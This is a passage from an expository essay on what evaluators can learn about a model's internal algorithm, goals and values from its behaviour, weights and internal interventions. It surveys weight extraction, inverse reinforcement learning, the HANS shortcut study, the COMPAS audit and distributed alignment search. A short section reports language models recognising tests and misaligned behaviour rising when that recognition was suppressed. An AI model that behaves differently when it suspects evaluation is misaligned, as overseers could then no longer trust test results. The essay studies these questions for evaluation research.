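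One of their examples is a freight planner who avoids a route for one period after each late delivery on it. One theory is that delays on the route persist into the next period, and another is that they do not. The planner never sends a shipment on the route just after a late one, so the planner's records cannot test either theory, however many there are, but a single shipment sent at that time could.

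Bayes' rule shows why more records do not help an investigator tell equivalent hypotheses apart. After each observation, the investigator multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities each gave to that observation. Equivalent hypotheses give every observation the same probability, so the ratio is always 1. An investigator who begins with odds of three to one will still have those odds after a million observations.

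Reaching every internal state is not enough to tell two candidate models apart either. Murjani and Patel describe a maze in which one candidate model remembers a cue and the other does not. An investigator who only waits takes the first model through all its states but misses the difference between the models, which appears only when someone runs to the end of the maze. Similarly, an evaluator could put an AI model into every relevant state and still not learn which decision rule it uses, because she never asked a question whose answer depends on the state.

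When the two candidates are finite machines, the algorithm can check whether they are equivalent and, if they differ, find an experiment that distinguishes them. It agreed with an exhaustive check on all 3,700 pairs tested. But someone has to write down both candidates first, so the algorithm can't rule out a candidate that nobody has thought of.

### Recovering a finite-state machine

The remaining results concern how much testers who can choose their inputs freely can learn about a system's internal organisation from its outputs. The oldest are about finite-state machines, which have a fixed number of internal states. Each input symbol moves the machine to a new state and produces an output.

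In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore proved that, for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, some different machine would have given the same results. Knowing a limit on the number of states lets the experimenter rule out some of these alternatives. For example, a machine that outputs 0 until it has received one particular sequence of 50 symbols needs about 50 states to track its place in the sequence. If the experimenter knows that the machine being tested has at most 40 states, she can rule this one out. Moore showed that such a limit makes identification possible when the machine can get from any state to any other and no two of its states behave alike.

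*Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (Dana Angluin, 1987) gives an efficient method for learning a machine that accepts or rejects strings of symbols. The learner asks whether the machine accepts particular strings. Occasionally the learner also proposes a complete machine, and a teacher either confirms it or supplies a string on which it is wrong. The number of questions grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample. Such a teacher is rarely available for a black box, so practical tools replace it with statistical testing, as Murjani and Patel note. The tools' guarantees are therefore subject to the same limits as other random tests.

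Angluin's learner always finds the smallest machine that gives the right answers, which may not be the machine being tested. For example, a machine that reports whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s needs only two states, "odd" and "even". Another machine could use four states to count the 1s modulo four and report "odd" when the count is 1 or 3. The two machines give the same answer on every string, so the learner returns the two-state machine whichever one it is testing. If it is testing the modulo-four counter, it has found a rational reconstruction rather than the operative rule.

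### Recovering a network's weights

A neural network's outputs can sometimes reveal its weights, up to certain symmetries. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, does not change the function the network computes. In a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights does not change the function either. In 1994 Charles Fefferman proved that, for typical networks with the smooth activation function tanh, the outputs determine the weights except for symmetries of this kind.

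Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that the outputs of many ReLU networks determine their architecture and weights, up to reordering and rescaling. In experiments they recovered the first layer of small networks with two to four layers, and most of the second layer of two-layer networks. But if one neuron is always off when another is on, a small change to the weight between them may not affect the output, in which case no test can reveal the weight's exact value.

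Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, recovered whole networks. Their largest had one hidden layer and 100,480 parameters. They needed about three million queries and less than an hour, and the copy agreed with the original on all inputs to within 2⁻²⁵, or about 0.00000003. Their method has several requirements:

- The tester knows the architecture, including the number of neurons in each layer.
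- The tester can enter any real numbers as inputs.
- The network returns its raw numerical output, not just a label, and computes it with 64-bit precision.
- Every activation function is a ReLU.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, removed the first requirement by recovering both the architecture and the weights of fully connected ReLU networks. One network had 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons each and 10 outputs, for a total of about 55,000 parameters. The faster of their two methods recovered it in 44 minutes with about eight million queries. Testers who can see activations need far fewer inputs. A theorem by Sarangi and colleagues implies that, for a typical tanh network of the same size, the activations of all layers on 785 inputs would determine every weight.

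The P and Q networks agree on every pair of 0s and 1s, but if a tester could enter 0.5 for both *a* and *b*, the P network would output 1 and the Q network would output 0. Weight recovery relies on inputs of this kind. Someone using a language model through an ordinary text interface can only enter text, and no text corresponds to a point halfway between two words.

Language models also contain attention heads, for which the theory is less complete. In January 2026, *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* described the general question for deep attention networks as open. Konda (2026), in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, has since settled it for networks made only of single-head attention layers, without the multi-layer perceptrons and residual stream of a real transformer. In typical cases, the outputs of such a network determine how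 strongly each layer makes one position attend to another, but not the query and key matrices that a head multiplies together to get those strengths, because infinitely many pairs of matrices have the same product.

There are exceptions. In one of Konda's examples, with two positions and three layers, the second layer always makes the two positions identical. The third layer's attention pattern then has no effect on the output, so no test of inputs and outputs can reveal it. Even when the outputs determine a layer's pattern, its effect may be very hard to measure. A tester could measure the output's slope, curvature and higher derivatives at an input of zero. In a one-layer network, the last layer's pattern first affects the third derivative, but in a four-layer network it does not affect any derivative before the 55th.

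*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes (2026)* reports that, under certain assumptions, if two models behave identically, an invertible affine map (one that stretches, rotates and shifts) turns the final-layer activations of one into those of the other. Linear probes can then read the same information from either model's final layer. The P and Q networks must violate those assumptions, because only Q's middle layer distinguishes (0, 1) from (1, 0), and no map can recover that distinction from P's activations.

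An evaluator with a perfect copy of the weights would still not know which algorithm the model runs. For example, we know every number in the small network with activations 2*a* + *b* and *a* + 2*b*, and it still fits both the P and the Q description. Recovering the weights gives an outside evaluator a network to examine and intervene on, but that network takes the same steps as the original only if the black box contains a network of the assumed kind. If it contained a different program that computes the same function, the recovery method would return the same weights.

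### Inferring goals from behaviour

Evaluators may also want to know what a model is trying to achieve. Researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to try to infer an agent's reward function from its behavior. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether this inference is possible when the agent may be irrational in unknown ways. They wrote about human preferences, but the mathematics applies to any agent.

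Armstrong and Mindermann split an agent into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The planner includes all the agent's biases and mistakes, and it turns a reward function into a policy, which specifies an action for every situation. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with the observed policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. They assume the observer already knows π completely, so further observation cannot help. They prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces π.

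Suppose a travel assistant always books the cheapest flight. Here are two ways to split its behaviour:

| Reward for a flight | Planner | Flight booked |
|---|---|---|
| Minus the price | Choose the highest reward | The cheapest |
| The price | Choose the lowest reward | The cheapest |

Both splits predict the same booking from any list of flights. But if a developer combined the inferred reward with a new planner that maximizes reward, the assistant would book the cheapest flights under the first split and the most expensive under the second.

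Choosing the simplest split does little to decide between the two in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and reward, and reversing the sign of both takes very little extra code.

Preferring simplicity also favours some useless ways of splitting a policy into a planner and a reward. One of them gives a reward of 1 for whatever the agent actually does and 0 for everything else, and its planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. A program for any planner and reward that together produce the policy can generate the policy by applying the planner to the reward, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The useless split needs only a few lines more than that shortest program, so it is always close to the simplest.

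The split that people would consider reasonable is probably longer, because it has to separate what the agent wants from its systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but do not prove it. They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when a friend is acting against her own wishes.

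Daniel Kokotajlo replied in a 2019 essay that the argument proves too much, because it would also apply to physics. One can split the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions in useless ways, such as treating the whole history as a law, yet physicists still use simplicity to choose between theories. This is a good reason to doubt that program length captures what scientists mean by simplicity. It helps less with the reversed reward, which is not just a list of what happened and seems about as simple as the original on any measure.

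Other researchers have asked how much one can infer after making an assumption about the planner. A common assumption is that the agent is noisily rational, choosing each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. If such an agent chooses A 73% of the time and B 27% of the time, A's value exceeds B's by ln(73/27), or about 1. One can infer this difference from the choices, but not the two values, because adding the same amount to both would leave the probabilities unchanged.

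More varied observations can reduce the remaining ambiguity. Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Łukasz Szpruch showed in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that an observer can recover the reward of this kind of noisy agent, up to a constant, by watching it in sufficiently different environments. Joar Skalse and colleagues worked out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023) which rewards remain possible under various kinds of data, and when the differences between them matter. Some ambiguity is harmless because all the remaining rewards lead to the same policy. Both papers take the form of the planner as given, so they answer a narrower question than Armstrong and Mindermann's.

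Examining the travel assistant's internals could rule out some splits. For example, if the assistant compares prices before it books, its planner does not ignore the reward. The reversed reward is harder to exclude. If the assistant computes each price and selects the smallest, either row of the table describes those steps correctly, just as a researcher can swap the labels 0 and 1 on an intermediate value without making a mistake.

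## Behavioural experiments and audits

No list of flights could distinguish the two descriptions of the travel assistant's reward, but most rival rules predict different choices in some situations, and a tester can look for those situations. Suppose the booking site lists flights from cheapest to most expensive, and the assistant has always booked the first one. Its bookings fit both "book the cheapest flight" and "book the first flight on the list". If the tester shuffles the list so that the cheapest flight is no longer first, the next booking will refute at least one of these rules.

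The tester writes down two rules, finds inputs on which their outputs differ, and runs the model on those inputs. If the rules disagree on one input in 10,000, a tester who samples at random, as the bounds in the previous section assume, needs about 10,000 inputs to expect one informative test. A tester who knows both rules can construct such an input. But the test only compares the rules she thought of. For example, an assistant that books the cheapest of the first ten flights would pass the shuffled test whenever the list had ten or fewer flights.

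### Word overlap in place of inference

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, applied this method to natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by working out who paid whom, or by answering "entails" whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. The two rules give different answers for the premise "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains the same words but does not entail the hypothesis.

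A model could realistically have learned the overlap rule because the training data favoured it. In MNLI, a standard training set of 392,702 sentence pairs, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 pairs that supported the rule and only 261 that contradicted it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contained a negation and the hypothesis did not, so a model could learn a separate rule for negation and keep the overlap rule for everything else.

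McCoy and colleagues also defined two narrower rules. The subsequence rule assumes that a premise entails any unbroken run of words within it, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced". The constituent rule assumes that a premise entails any complete clause within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept". For each of the three rules, they wrote five templates on which the rule gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, for a total of 30,000, and called the test set HANS.

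They trained four models on MNLI, including BERT, which was then among the best language models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score 50% on HANS.

| Model | MNLI test set | HANS, rule gives right answer | HANS, overlap rule wrong | HANS, subsequence rule wrong | HANS, constituent rule wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA (ignores word order) | 72 | 97–100 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
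| ESIM (reads words in sequence) | 77 | 98–100 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN (uses a parse tree) | 67 | 93–96 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95–99 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

The questions were not too hard for people. Three linguists answered 97% correctly, and 95 online participants averaged 76%. The participants did about equally well whether or not the correct answer was "entailment", while the models' failures were almost all on one of these two types of question.

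These results show that BERT did not reliably apply the correct rules of inference, but not that it used the overlap rule. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that the models behaved consistently with the three rules. A model that strictly used the overlap rule would score 0% on every template where the rule fails. BERT scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped subject and object, but 39% on pairs such as the premise "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and the hypothesis "The actor saw the doctor". Because every hypothesis in HANS consists entirely of words from its premise, HANS alone cannot separate the overlap rule from a tendency to answer "entailment" for short, simple sentences. Pairs in the same style with less overlap could separate them. DA, by design, receives no information about word order, so it cannot have worked out who paid whom.

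When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT's score on HANS rose to 100%. In a further experiment, they left some sentence types out of the added data and tested BERT on those types. It scored 0% on passive premises that entail the hypothesis. The added data still included many passive premises that don't entail it, and BERT had probably learned to answer "not entailment" to passives in general. So training against one shortcut can produce another, and a high score on the original test would not reveal it.

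In 2020 McCoy, Junghyun Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, varying only the random elements of training. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI questions, but their scores on the subject–object swaps ranged from 0% to 66%. Larger models have since done much better on HANS, though the dataset is public and recent models may have trained on it. Nick McKenna and colleagues reported another shortcut in 2023, finding that large language models tended to answer "entailment" when the hypothesis was stated in their training data, regardless of the premise.

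### Predicting orbits without Newton

Different rules can give the same answers on everything a model was trained to do. One astronomer might predict a planet's next position by continuing its ellipse, as Kepler did, and another by computing the gravitational force on it, as Newton did. If both do it well, their predictions match. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish such rules by giving a model new tasks to learn. Many functions fit a small set of examples, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to choose some of those functions over others. A model that works with masses, positions and velocities should easily learn other quantities that depend on them.

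Their test, the inductive bias probe, went as follows for planetary orbits:

1. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position of each body. On new systems its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.
2. They made 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In each dataset, the quantity to predict was a different simple function of the planet's Newtonian state, which consists of its relative position, its relative velocity and the masses involved.
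3. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each dataset, meaning that they trained it a little further, and recorded its predictions for other orbits.
4. For many pairs of orbits, they measured how similar the copies' predictions were. They compared the result with an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state as its input.

Unlike the oracle, the fine-tuned copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

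Vafa and colleagues then tested for gravity directly. They fine-tuned the model on 1% of the true force vectors in our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and searched automatically for a short formula that fitted its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of predictions, including cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same search on the oracle's predictions found Newton's law every time.

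They concluded that the model extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that it doesn't use Newton's law. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned model, which computes a single function, so the five formulas suggest that no short formula fits that function well, not that the model switches between laws.

A transformer trained on records of the board game Othello chose a legal move 99.9% of the time. When the probe fine-tuned it, however, the model tended to treat two different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. This fits a specific rival rule, in which the model tracks just enough of the board to find the legal moves. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst has to specify a candidate rule like this before the probe can test for it.

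Fine-tuning also changes the model, so the probe measures what the model learns easily, not the steps it took before fine-tuning. Evans proposed this kind of evidence when he asked which new sentences a speaker would understand after learning ten. The evidence is relevant to which rule the model uses, but a model might compute a planet's velocity when predicting its next position and still fail to connect that velocity to a new output.

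In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to details of the training. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so nothing indicated which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that the best linear readout of a coordinate from its token in the trained model had an R² of only 0.86, which is too imprecise to compute the distances needed to calculate gravity.

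Liu and colleagues then trained their own models on continuous coordinates, adding some noise to make the models robust. A model given the last 100 positions encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the forces less well (about 0.9). A model given only the last two positions showed the reverse pattern, with an R² of about 0.999 for the forces. They call the first model Keplerian and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian model predicted orbits more accurately.

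If the original model was also roughly Keplerian, Vafa and colleagues were right that it had not learned Newton's mechanics, but it may have used a more coherent procedure than they thought. Liu and colleagues did not test this by intervening on the model. They used linear probes on a simplified version of the task, and a probe can find a quantity that the model never used. Over a short interval, the force on a planet is roughly proportional to its next position minus twice its current position plus its previous one. A probe might therefore recover the force from the model's finished prediction of the next position, rather than from a step that led to that prediction.

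A 2024 conclusion based on models' behaviour has turned out to be partly wrong. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan and reconstructed the street map implied by each model's outputs. The maps contained many impossible streets, so Vafa's team concluded that the models had not learned the real one. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the model trained on random routes. For 99.6% of intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from the activations at least 90% of the time. When they edited the encoded position, the model usually chose its next turn as if the taxi had moved.

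They traced most of the illegal turns to moments when the model lost track of its position, often on the kind of long journey that was rare in training. When they strengthened the signal for the correct position, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. A model with a good map but poor tracking can therefore make errors similar to those of a model with a bad map. But the conclusion from the behavioural tests seems right for the two models trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes, in which only 13% and 17% of intersections reached the 90% standard.

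It is also unclear how far the orbit result extends to other models. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* objects to calling the orbit model a "foundation model", a term usually reserved for large models with many uses. According to MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, the researchers limited their claim to what models have done so far, not what they could do. They also ran a small test on three large language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without being told that the values were forces, and most of the predictions for the missing values were poor. Since these models can state Newton's law on request, the poor predictions show that they failed to apply the law even though they had learned it.

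### Estimating weights from choices

When researchers don't have a specific pair of rules in mind, they often assume a general form for the rule and estimate its parameters. In policy capturing, a method from the psychology of judgement, a researcher shows a judge many cases that vary on the same few factors and fits a formula to the judge's ratings. Conjoint analysis, common in market research, fits a formula to people's choices between options with randomly varied features.

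A typical conjoint model gives each feature a weight, treats an option's value as the weighted sum of its features, and assumes that the chooser is noisily rational in the sense of the previous section. Suppose a language model recommends flats. If it chooses a flat with a balcony over an otherwise identical one in 73% of trials, the balcony's weight is ln(73/27), or about 1. If it chooses a flat that costs €100 less in 88% of trials, the weight of a €100 saving is about 2. A balcony is then worth about €50 of rent to the model, provided the effect of rent is proportional to the amount. Researchers can use such estimates to check models' own reports of their weights.

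The random variation matters because, in real listings, flats with balconies may also be newer, larger and more expensive. A record of past choices might therefore not show which feature made the difference.

In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (1960), the psychologist Paul Hoffman warned against reading such a formula as a description of how the judge thinks. He took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy, where two minerals, such as calcite and aragonite, can have the same chemical composition but different crystal structures. Similarly, a linear formula may reproduce a clinician's judgements even if the clinician never weighs and adds anything.

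For example, suppose an admissions officer receives two scores from 1 to 5 for each applicant and uses the lower one as the applicant's rating. If all 25 combinations are equally common, the best linear formula for predicting the ratings is half the first score plus half the second, minus 0.8. Its predictions correlate with the officer's ratings at about 0.86. An analyst might report that the officer gives the two scores equal weight, although the higher score has no effect on an applicant's rating when the scores differ.

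A well-chosen pair of applicants shows how the two rules differ. The formula gives 2.2 both to an applicant with scores of 5 and 1 and to one with two scores of 3. The officer rates the first applicant 1 and the second 3. This difference is mostly hidden in random cases because both rules favour higher scores. Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan pointed out in 1974 that linear formulas generally do well when each factor pushes the judgement in one direction, so a good linear fit is weak evidence that the judge uses a linear rule.

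Even when a linear model fits someone's choices perfectly, it may not show the steps they used to choose. One person might choose between two flats by adding up the weighted features of each and comparing the totals. Another might compare the flats one feature at a time, subtracting the second flat's weighted value from the first's, and take the first flat if the differences add up to more than zero. The difference between two sums equals the sum of the differences, so both people always make the same choice. No choice experiment can therefore distinguish the two procedures, although eye movements might in a person, and an intervention might in a network.

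### Do language models have coherent preferences?

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for values in language models by asking them to choose between the outcomes in many pairs. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, assuming that it varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability of preferring *x* to *y* is then Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They reported that this formula fits large models' choices well and that larger models had fewer preference cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. They concluded that language models have coherent value systems and do not merely repeat biases in their training data.

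The consistency is evidence against random answering. If a model chose at random within each pair, about a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle. But any rule that gives each outcome a number and picks the higher one will avoid cycles, whatever the number measures. A model that always chose the more pleasantly worded description would also look coherent. To exclude that rule, a tester would have to describe the same outcomes in different words and check whether the ranking stayed the same.

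Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, applied this kind of check to surveys that compare language models with human cultures. They tested three assumptions behind such surveys and found serious problems with all of them. The first is that the measured alignment with a culture reflects the model rather than the survey's design, but small changes in how they presented the questions could change the results. The second is that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, which it did not reliably do. The third is that a prompt can reliably make a model represent a given culture, but prompting had erratic effects.

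Both findings can be true. Cultural surveys differ from choices between outcomes, and a model may rank outcomes consistently within each format but differently across formats. The format can also create a ranking. If a model is nearly indifferent but has to choose, a slight bias from the wording will decide the choice, and after enough repetitions that bias will appear as a preference in the fitted utilities. An option to answer "no preference" would help reveal such cases.

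Mazeika and colleagues' results are therefore evidence of how models rank outcomes when asked in a particular way. To show that models have values that guide their behaviour, researchers would also need evidence that the rankings persist across formats and predict what the models do in other tasks. Khan and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume this.

### Reconstructing a secret score

Auditors of a deployed system often have to work from existing records instead of choosing the inputs. The best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), kept the exact formula secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was charged with a new crime within two years.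 Among those who were not charged again, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk.

Northpointe replied that the scores meant the same thing for both groups. Among defendants with medium or high scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Both sets of figures were correct. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues and, separately, Alexandra Chouldechova soon proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can in general satisfy both standards of fairness.

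These figures describe the effects of the scores, and many different formulas could have produced them. ProPublica also fitted a regression to the scores themselves, which is closer to examining the formula. It found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to receive a higher score, even after allowing for criminal history, later offences, age and sex. This suggested that race played a role, although Northpointe said that race was not an input.

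The result depended on how the regression handled age. ProPublica grouped defendants into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), so the regression treated a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same age. If scores fall steeply with age within a band, and the Black defendants in that band are younger on average, the regression will attribute part of the effect of age to race.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to recover how Northpointe's scores actually depend on age. They plotted the scores against age and looked at the lowest scores at each age. Defendants with the lowest scores should have little besides age to raise them, so these scores trace the part of the formula that depends on age alone. That part was nonlinear, although Northpointe had described the formula as a weighted sum that included age. After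 subtracting it from the scores, they found that the remainder did not necessarily depend on race.

The records show at most that COMPAS does not necessarily use race. The reanalysis produced a rule without race that fits the data about as well as ProPublica's rule with it, which undermines ProPublica's inference but does not prove its rule wrong. The records also lacked many of the answers to the questionnaire that COMPAS uses. Rudin, Wang and Coker found some defendants with long criminal histories and low violence scores, which could reflect errors in the data entered or features of the formula that they could not see. None of this affects ProPublica's finding of unequal error rates, because that comparison did not assume a formula.

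Auditors of language models can submit invented cases and change one detail at a time. ProPublica could not do this with COMPAS, for example by varying a defendant's age and keeping everything else the same. In 2025 Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks had several commercial and open models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, screen job applicants. They changed the names on otherwise identical CVs to suggest a different race or sex. With simple prompts that asked the models to avoid discrimination, they found little bias. When they added realistic details, such as a description of a real company and an instruction to accept only the best candidates, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female applicants.

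Because only the names changed, the experiment supports the claim that the name affected the decision in those prompts, but it does not show how the models used the name. A model might infer the applicant's race and adjust its assessment, or it might have a separate association for each name. Testing new names could help distinguish these two rules. The study also tested the models in simulated hiring rather than in an employer's own system, whose prompts could change the result again.

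### Models that recognise tests

Language models can often tell a test from ordinary use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to classify transcripts as evaluations or real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. The same year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said it suspected a test, and that misaligned behaviour increased in some cases when researchers suppressed internal representations related to that suspicion. The main effect of this ability is to make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use, especially when the test concerns safety and looks artificial. It does less to weaken conclusions from failures such as BERT's on HANS, because a model that applied the correct rules would have had no evident reason to hide it.

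## Matching a network's internals to an algorithm by intervention

Replacing one intermediate value can distinguish procedures P and Q, even though behavioural tests cannot. Both procedures output 0 on the input (0, 0). A researcher then replaces the first intermediate value with its value on (1, 1) and leaves the second unchanged.

- In P, the first value is *a* OR *b*, which changes from 0 to 1. The second value, *a* AND *b*, is still 0, so the output becomes 1.
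- In Q, the first value is *a* AND NOT *b*, which is 0 on both inputs. Nothing changes, and the output is still 0.

This operation is called an interchange intervention. The base is the input the network runs on, here (0, 0), and the source is the input that supplies the new value, here (1, 1).

With four bases, four sources and two intermediate values, there are 32 possible single swaps. The P network's output matches P's prediction in all 32 and Q's in 20. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps in which the network and the algorithm agree, so the P network has an IIA of 100% for P and 62.5% for Q. Q, the wrong algorithm, scores well above zero because many swaps change neither the network's output nor Q's, and because two binary outputs often agree by chance.

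### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is the main formal account of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. It treats both as causal models, which are sets of variables with a function for each variable that computes its value from the values of others. The network's variables are its activations, and the algorithm's are its inputs, intermediate values and output. An alignment map τ translates the network's variables into the algorithm's.

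Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, state the condition as an equation. Let *L* be the network, *H* the algorithm, *x* an input and *i* an intervention on the network. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network under τ if, for every *x* and *i*,

τ(*L*ᵢ(*x*)) = *H*_τ(*i*)(τ(*x*)).

On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, she translates the input and the intervention first, then runs the algorithm. Both procedures must give the same result.

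If *i* is no intervention, the equation only requires the activations to translate into the right intermediate values on ordinary runs, which a probe could check. With interventions, it also requires the rest of the network to use those values as the algorithm does. Real networks rarely satisfy the equation exactly, so researchers report IIA, which measures how close they come. According to Méloux and colleagues, a perfect score for all variables means that every possible swap has the same effect in the network and in the algorithm.

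The recorded activations of the small network with activations 2*a* + *b* and *a* + 2*b* fit P under one alignment map and Q under another, but the extra requirement decides between them. Suppose the later layers output 1 exactly when the first neuron is above 0.5 and the second is below 2.5. If we run the network on (0, 0) and copy in the first neuron's activation from (1, 1), the activations become 3 and 0, and the output is 1. This matches P's prediction under its map but not Q's under its own.

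### Distributed alignment search

That test assumed that each neuron holds one intermediate value. Trained networks often spread a value over many neurons, and a single neuron can contribute to several values. Geiger, Wu and colleagues give a small example, a network that computes *a* AND *b* with two neurons:

- first neuron: 0.94*a* − 0.34*b*
- second neuron: 0.34*a* + 0.94*b*
- output: "true" if the two activations add up to more than 1.8.

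The network is right on all four inputs. The obvious algorithm copies *a* into one variable and *b* into another, then checks that both are 1. To test it, we take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and replace the first variable's base value with its source value. The algorithm now has two 1s and outputs "true". In the network, doing the same to the first neuron gives activations of 0.60 and 0.94, which add up to 1.54, so the output is "false".

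The first test failed because it looked for the variables in single neurons, so it does not rule out the algorithm. The network's weights rotate the point (*a*, *b*) by 20 degrees. If we rotate the activations back, the two coordinates are exactly *a* and *b*. Swapping the first of these coordinates and then restoring the rotation gives "true", as the algorithm predicts, and the results of all other swaps also match the algorithm's predictions.

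In a real layer with hundreds of neurons nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, finds one by training:

1. The researcher writes down an algorithm and chooses a layer of the network. She also decides how many dimensions of that layer each intermediate variable may occupy.
2. She draws a base input and a source input, swaps the variable in the algorithm and records the algorithm's output. This is the target.
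3. She runs the network on both inputs, rotates the layer's activations, copies the dimensions assigned to the variable from source to base, rotates back and lets the remaining layers finish.
4. She compares the network's output with the target and adjusts the rotation slightly to bring them closer. The network's own weights do not change.
5. After many repetitions, she measures IIA on pairs of inputs that she did not use for training.

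Some dimensions don't belong to any variable. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes them as a subspace for activity that doesn't affect the behaviour being studied. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, a later version of the method that also learns how many dimensions each variable needs, and used it on Alpaca, a large language model. Without it, researchers have to find the number of dimensions by trial and error.

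Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried DAS on two tasks. In the hierarchical equality task, the input is four objects *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, and the correct answer is "true" if the pairs *w*, *x* and *y*, *z* are both equal or both unequal, written (*w* = *x*) = (*y* = *z*). Two circles followed by two squares give "true", and so do a circle and a square followed by a star and a triangle. Psychologists use the task to test abstract reasoning in children and animals. The researchers trained a simple network until it made no errors, then tested whether it computes *w* = *x* and *y* = *z* as intermediate steps. DAS found an alignment with an IIA of 100%.

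The second task was natural language inference with sentences that differ in one word, such as "dog" in the premise and "mammal" in the hypothesis. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the first word entails the second. DAS again reached 100% IIA, this time on a language model fine-tuned for the task. But the dimensions that seemed to hold this relation could be split into one part for each word. The model had stored the two words separately and had not yet computed their relation. IIA could not distinguish storing the words from storing their relation, because swapping either has the same effect on the answer. The researchers found no such split in the equality task, and they concluded that the network in that task computes the two equalities.

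Perfect IIA at a layer therefore does not establish that the network has computed the variable by that layer. The layer may store only the information that later layers use to compute it.

### With an unrestricted map, any algorithm fits

DAS in its original form allows only rotations and similar linear maps. The definition of causal abstraction contains no such limit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any function that is reversible, so that every state of a layer has exactly one translation and can be recovered from it. They proved that some such map then aligns any network that solves a task with any algorithm for that task, and that every interchange intervention comes out as the algorithm predicts. The theorem has five assumptions:

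1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts and digital images can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so that no layer loses information about the input.
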